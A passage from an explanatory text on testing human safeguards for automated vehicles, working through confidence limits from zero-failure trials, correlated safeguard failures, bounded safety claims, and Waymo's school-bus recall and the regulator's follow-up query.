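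Kress-Gazit and colleagues also show how easily conditions can change during a trial of a learned policy. Their robot folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed in all 8 attempts from the same starting positions. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of 8 failures would have been about 1 in 4,400.

A similar change in the example car's surroundings could be mistaken for an effect of the display. Suppose the evaluators tested the ordinary-dashboard group in May and the explanation group in June, when the sun was higher and the cameras worked better. The explanation group might have fewer crashes because the policy made fewer mistakes. Testing both groups in each session, in random order, would prevent this.

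## What the results support and when they stop holding

Suppose the evaluators of the example car have counted how many drivers intervened in time. The count describes those drivers in those scenarios. A manufacturer usually wants to claim more, for instance that owners will prevent crashes on the road for years to come.

### What a clean result proves

If 60 drivers each meet one surprise obstacle and all of them brake in time, their true failure rate could still be well above zero. When the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent drivers all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

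*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If none of the 60 drivers fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on drivers' failure rate in emergencies with this car is 4.9%. At that rate, the trial would still have a one in 20 chance of recording no failures.

| Drivers | Failures | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 2 | 10.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
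| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

If no driver fails, dividing 3 by the number of drivers gives nearly the same answer. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 with one. Very few companies can run surprise trials with 3,000 drivers on a test track. Trials with people can therefore show that the failure rate is below a few per cent, but if it must be below 0.1%, most of the protection has to come from something other than the driver.

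These limits also assume that the company reports every trial. If a company tests 60 drivers, sees a failure, adjusts the display slightly and tests another 60, and keeps repeating this, it will eventually get a trial with no failures by luck. If the true failure rate stays at 4.9%, ten trials have a 40% chance of producing at least one with no failures. An assessor should ask how many trials came before the one in the report.

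### Why 60 people in 10 scenarios are not 600 trials

Evaluators can collect results faster by putting each driver through several scenarios. Sixty drivers in 10 scenarios give 600 results, and if all 600 are successes, the failure rate appears to be below 0.5%. But a driver who reacts slowly in one scenario will probably react slowly in the next, so the tenth result from the same person adds less information than the first.

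The standard correction uses the within-person correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if a person's results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* results per person, the effective number of trials is

total results / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.3, the 600 results count as 600/3.7, or about 162.

| Within-person correlation | Effective trials | Limit on the failure rate after 600 successes |
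|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 316 | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 162 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

Giving each person more scenarios soon adds little information. At a correlation of 0.3, 60 people would provide no more than 60/0.3 = 200 effective independent trials, however many scenarios each completed. Reaching 2,995 effective trials with 10 scenarios each would take 1,109 people.

Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from a trial with no failures, because everyone has the same perfect score. They have to take it from an earlier trial in which some people failed, or assume a high value. The correction is also only approximate here, because statisticians designed it for averages, not for limits based on zero failures. It accounts only for differences between people. All 60 drivers met the same 10 scenarios, so the result applies to an eleventh only if there is reason to think it is similar.

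### From a pass rate to a rate on the road

Evaluators choose scenarios for how informative they are, not how common they are. To estimate failures on the road, they have to weight each scenario by its exposure, meaning how often the car will encounter it. If situation *i* occurs *f*ᵢ times per million kilometres and drivers fail in a share *p*ᵢ of cases, the expected number of failures per million kilometres is the sum of *f*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ over all situations.

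In this invented example, every situation requires the driver to intervene.

| Situation | Failures in the trial | Occurrences per million km | Expected failures per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked lorry, alarm sounds | 2 of 100 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Parked lorry, no alarm | 30 of 100 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Several alarms at once | 10 of 100 | 4 | 0.4 |

Drivers failed in 42 of 300 trials, or 14%. On the road they would fail 1.1 times in 25 occurrences, or 4.4%, because the situation they handle worst is rare. If silent failures occurred 10 times per million kilometres instead of once, the expected number of driver failures would rise from 1.1 to 3.8 without any change in the trial results. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence of how often each situation occurs on the road as well as how often drivers fail in it, and a software update can change both.

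Weighting does not help with a situation that nobody listed, because the sum gives it a weight of zero. Suppose the manufacturer's cars have driven a million kilometres without meeting such a situation. At 95% confidence, it could still occur up to 3 times per million kilometres. If drivers always failed in it, that would add up to 3 failures per million kilometres, nearly three times the total for all the listed situations. Driving 100 million kilometres without meeting it would reduce the limit to 0.03 per million kilometres, provided someone reviewing the records would have recognised it.

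In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes such a situation. California's highway police sometimes slow traffic on a freeway by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on. Hogan had never heard of this before moving to the state, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. A Waymo robotaxi tried to drive past it. In November 2026 the company issued a recall covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Local experts like those interviewed in Birmingham could have listed both situations.

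### When safeguards fail together

A manufacturer may argue that the driver need not be very reliable because the car also has a monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of hazards and the driver misses 20%. Both miss 5% × 20% = 1% of hazards if the monitor brakes the car by itself, the driver watches the road as carefully as without a monitor, and their misses are unrelated.

The result is very different if the monitor only sounds an alarm and the driver acts only on alarms, because intervention then requires both to work. No alarm sounds in 5% of cases, and the driver misses the alarm in another 19% (20% of the remaining 95%). Intervention therefore fails in 24% of cases, which is higher than the failure rate of either the monitor (5%) or the driver (20%) alone. If the driver also noticed half of the hazards that set off no alarm, the figure would fall only to 21.5%, so most of the improvement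 would have to come from better responses to alarms.

Safeguards that can each stop the car may still fail for the same reason. In the following invented example, fog affects 10% of cases and makes both the monitor and the driver less reliable.

| Conditions | Share of cases | Monitor misses | Driver misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 2% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Fog | 10% | 32% | 65% | 20.8% |
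| Overall | 100% | 5% | 20% | 2.35% |

The overall miss rates are still 5% and 20%, but the monitor and the driver both miss a hazard more than twice as often as the 1% expected from multiplying those rates. Testing them in separate trials would not reveal this. Evaluators have to test them together on the same hazards, under conditions that could weaken both.

Remote assistance can also fail when demand for it is highest. Waymo (2026) described such a case to California's Public Utilities Commission. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may cross. At about 5 p.m., these requests began to rise far above their usual number. Answers took longer, and some vehicles waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended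 its service at about 5:55 p.m.

During the 11 hours of the peak outage, 829 vehicles operated in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges of such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that vehicles there send fewer of them.

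### Putting the result into words

The claim "Drivers reliably intervene" is too vague to test or withdraw. A bounded statement gives the conditions along with the result. After a successful low-speed trial of the example car, such a statement might contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Software version | Driving policy 4.2, safety filter 2.0, monitor 1.7 |
| Operating domain | Dry motorways in daylight, at up to 60 km/h |
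| Operators | Private owners who had used the car for at least four weeks |
| Workload | Watching the road, with no phone or other task |
| Scenario | Parked lorry detectable from 150 metres, policy does not brake, alarm after 0.5 seconds |
| Result | 60 of 60 drivers stopped in time |
| Uncertainty | Failure rate of up to 4.9% at 95% confidence, for drivers like these in this scenario |

Changing any row can invalidate the result. The driver has 6.9 seconds after the alarm at 60 km/h but only 2.4 seconds at 100 km/h, so the trial does not support using the car at the higher speed. It also does not cover an owner who is reading a message, or a lorry that the monitor has missed.

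The 4.9% in the uncertainty row accounts for chance in which drivers took part, assuming they were a random sample of owners. It does not account for the possibility that volunteers are more careful than other owners, or that the simulator makes braking easier than it is on the road.

### The safety case and its objections

A safety case starts with the overall claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For the example car, the overall claim might be that it avoids stationary obstacles at least as well as a careful driver. Separate smaller claims would cover the braking filter, the monitor's detection rate, and the driver's response to an alarm. The bounded statement is evidence only for the claim about the driver's response.

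Evidence for a claim is easy to collect, so a good safety case also records the objections, which safety engineers call defeaters. Before they have the results, the engineers should decide what evidence would answer each one.

| Objection | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The drivers were expecting an emergency | Nobody had told them, and each driver's first critical event came after days of normal use |
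| The filter stopped the car, not the driver | Replays without the driver's input end in a collision |
| Monitor and driver fail in the same conditions | Joint trials in fog, glare and heavy rain |
| The list of scenarios is incomplete | Road records in which new kinds of situation have become rare |
| Owners will stop paying attention | Surprise trials with people who have owned the car for a year |
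| The car on sale has different software | Version records, plus new tests of everything the change could affect |

If a manufacturer lacks the evidence to answer an objection, it has to weaken its claim. A company that has only tested owners in their first four weeks can still claim that new owners respond well. It would need another safeguard for long-term owners, or a plan to test them before there are many of them.

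### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a claim can stop holding when software changes. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its vehicles already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the vehicles predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a vehicle waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the vehicle drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

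Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

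Every affected vehicle had the fix by 17 November 2025, but that does not show that the fix worked. Waymo believed the fix had meaningfully improved performance, as Shepardson reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025). The recall report mentions a successful validation but gives no scenarios, number of runs or error rate.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists later violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. In the January case, described earlier, the vehicle stopped correctly, but a remote assistant's wrong answer sent it past the bus. Correcting the vehicle's priorities could not have prevented this violation, which had a different cause. The NTSB later added an incident on 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating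 another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

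Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of recall procedures for software that companies keep updating, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. A query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

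Neither the regulator's observation nor Waymo's reply gives a failure rate. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. If there were 20 incidents in the 9 school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, yet the weekly number would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1. The fix could therefore have helped even if most incidents came after it, but it could not have ended the problem.

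The absence of citations since March could be strong evidence of improvement, at least in Austin. Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations in late 2025, an average of 1.5 a week. If about 20 school weeks passed between March and the query, we would expect 30 more violations at the old rate. Zero in 20 weeks would put the rate below 0.15 a week at 95% confidence, a tenth of the earlier rate.

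This calculation assumes that the district was still catching and citing violations, and that Waymo's vehicles were encountering buses, at the same rate as before. Austin is unusually able to catch violations because it fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a city without such cameras, a lack of citations would be much weaker evidence that no violations had occurred.

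In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues from the violations up to January that the failed fixes amount to a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. He also argues that the company's 100 million miles of experience prove little because most were driven on other software versions. Waymo had told an Austin television station that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human benchmarks.

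Koopman's point about software versions is strong, since by Waymo's own account a new release triggered the fault. The crash record also can't show that the vehicles handle school buses safely, because stops for them are such a tiny part of all driving that a vehicle could handle them badly and still have an excellent average. But "collapse" goes too far. The failed fixes are a reason to doubt Waymo's validation of new software, while the record of few injuries is still evidence about most other situations.

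His comparison with human drivers is weaker. He compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo vehicles in Austin, or 12%, with a rate of roughly 1% among human drivers. But robotaxis drive for much of the day, and if each drove ten times as far as a private car and met ten times as many buses, the gap would almost disappear. He also takes a police official's figure that about 98% of cited drivers received no second citation as a sign that people learn. But only about 1% of drivers receive a citation in a school term, so nearly all cited drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing.

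Human drivers make mistakes independently of one another, whereas one software release gave the same fault to over 3,000 robotaxis. For faults of this kind, the fleet is more like one driver than 3,000, and a year without incidents on old software is little evidence that the next release will be safe.

Koopman recommends removing school buses from the operating domain of Waymo's vehicles until the company can prove to school districts that it has solved the problem. The vehicles could, for example, avoid known bus stops at pick-up times or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Austin ISD had asked Waymo to stop operating during those hours, and the company declined. A temporary restriction like this follows naturally from a bounded claim, because the company can withdraw the claim for a situation where the evidence fails and keep the rest.

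### Changes that require new tests

A software update needs new tests even if it has nothing to do with the driver. Waymo's August release changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users and also disturbed its response to school buses, so testing only the prediction function would not have been enough. For the example car, the manufacturer should rerun the whole library of scenarios in simulation after every update. It should repeat the trials with people if the update changes which hazards need an intervention, when the alarm sounds, what the display shows, or how often the driver has to act.

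Moving to a new region changes the traffic, the law and the appearance of familiar objects. Waymo told the Austin station that it had collected data with the school district on different light patterns, which suggests that experience with one district's buses does not automatically carry over to another's. A new type of road can matter as much as a new city. In 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving after problems around construction zones. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, Hogan reports, California banned its vehicles from freeways, and the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. An assessor would want to know which closed-lane scenarios the June software had passed, and how many times.

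Adding vehicles per operator can turn an adequate response time into a dangerous one. Suppose each vehicle asks for help once an hour at random, and an answer takes 30 seconds on average. If *u* is the share of time for which the assistant is busy, a standard queueing formula (which assumes that the answers vary widely in length) gives an average wait of

30 × *u*/(1 − *u*) seconds.

| Vehicles per assistant | Share of time busy | Average wait before an answer begins |
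|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 15 s |
| 80 | 67% | 60 s |
| 108 | 90% | 270 s |

Doubling the fleet from 40 to 80 vehicles quadruples the wait, and at 120 the queue never clears. A pool of assistants who share requests would shorten the wait, but it would still rise steeply as the pool approaches capacity. Assistants under pressure may also answer faster and less accurately, so new trials should measure wrong answers as well as delays.

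Finally, operators can lose vigilance even if the software, roads and staffing stay the same, so a result from people with four weeks' experience should have an expiry date. The manufacturer can test separate groups of owners with the same unexpected event after one month, six months and a year.

### Field records that would test the claim

Driving on public roads after release provides far more evidence than any trial, but only if the company records the relevant data. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, is a useful model for what to record. The agency asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, the denominator missing from the arguments above. For each incident, it also asked for the exact software version, when the vehicle requested remote help, any video of the remote assistant's involvement, and how Waymo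 first learned of the incident.

Adapted to a car or robotaxi with a human safeguard, the record should contain:

- every encounter with a situation covered by the claim, whether or not anyone intervened;
- the versions of the policy, filter and monitor;
- the times at which the hazard became detectable, the alarm sounded, the operator acted and the vehicle responded;
- what the operator could see, and for a remote assistant the question and the answer;
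- the operator's workload, such as other open requests, and experience with the system;
- the outcome, and how the company found out about it.

Reviewers can find missed interventions by checking a random sample of the encounters in which nobody acted. For rare events, a second source such as bus cameras helps, and its overlap with the company's own monitoring gives an estimate of how many events both missed. For example, if the monitoring detects 20 violations, the cameras detect 15, and 10 appear in both lists, then the monitoring detected two-thirds of the violations on the cameras' list. If it also detected two-thirds of all violations, there were 20/(2/3) = 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so both missed about 5. The true number missed is probably higher, because blatant violations are likely to appear in both lists and subtle ones in neither.

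Experts also need to review unnecessary interventions. In its filing on the San Francisco power cut, Waymo notes that without a manual review of each stop, nobody can be sure in every case that the vehicle needed the help it received. Reviewers could replay a sample of requests without the assistant's answer and sort them into three groups: the answer helped, it made no difference, or it turned a correct decision into a wrong one, as in Austin in January. The last group is essential to judging whether the human safeguard does more good than harm, and it cannot be identified from a count of interventions, which companies do not publish anyway.

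The company should decide in advance which results would make it withdraw the claim. Suppose it claims that its vehicles wrongly pass a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters. Confirming this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation, with no relevant change to the software. If the true rate were one in 10,000, that many encounters would produce 3 violations on average, and 7 or more only about 3% of the time. The company could therefore commit to keeping its vehicles away from loading school buses as soon as it counts a seventh violation, or sooner if a violation has a cause that its tests did not cover.
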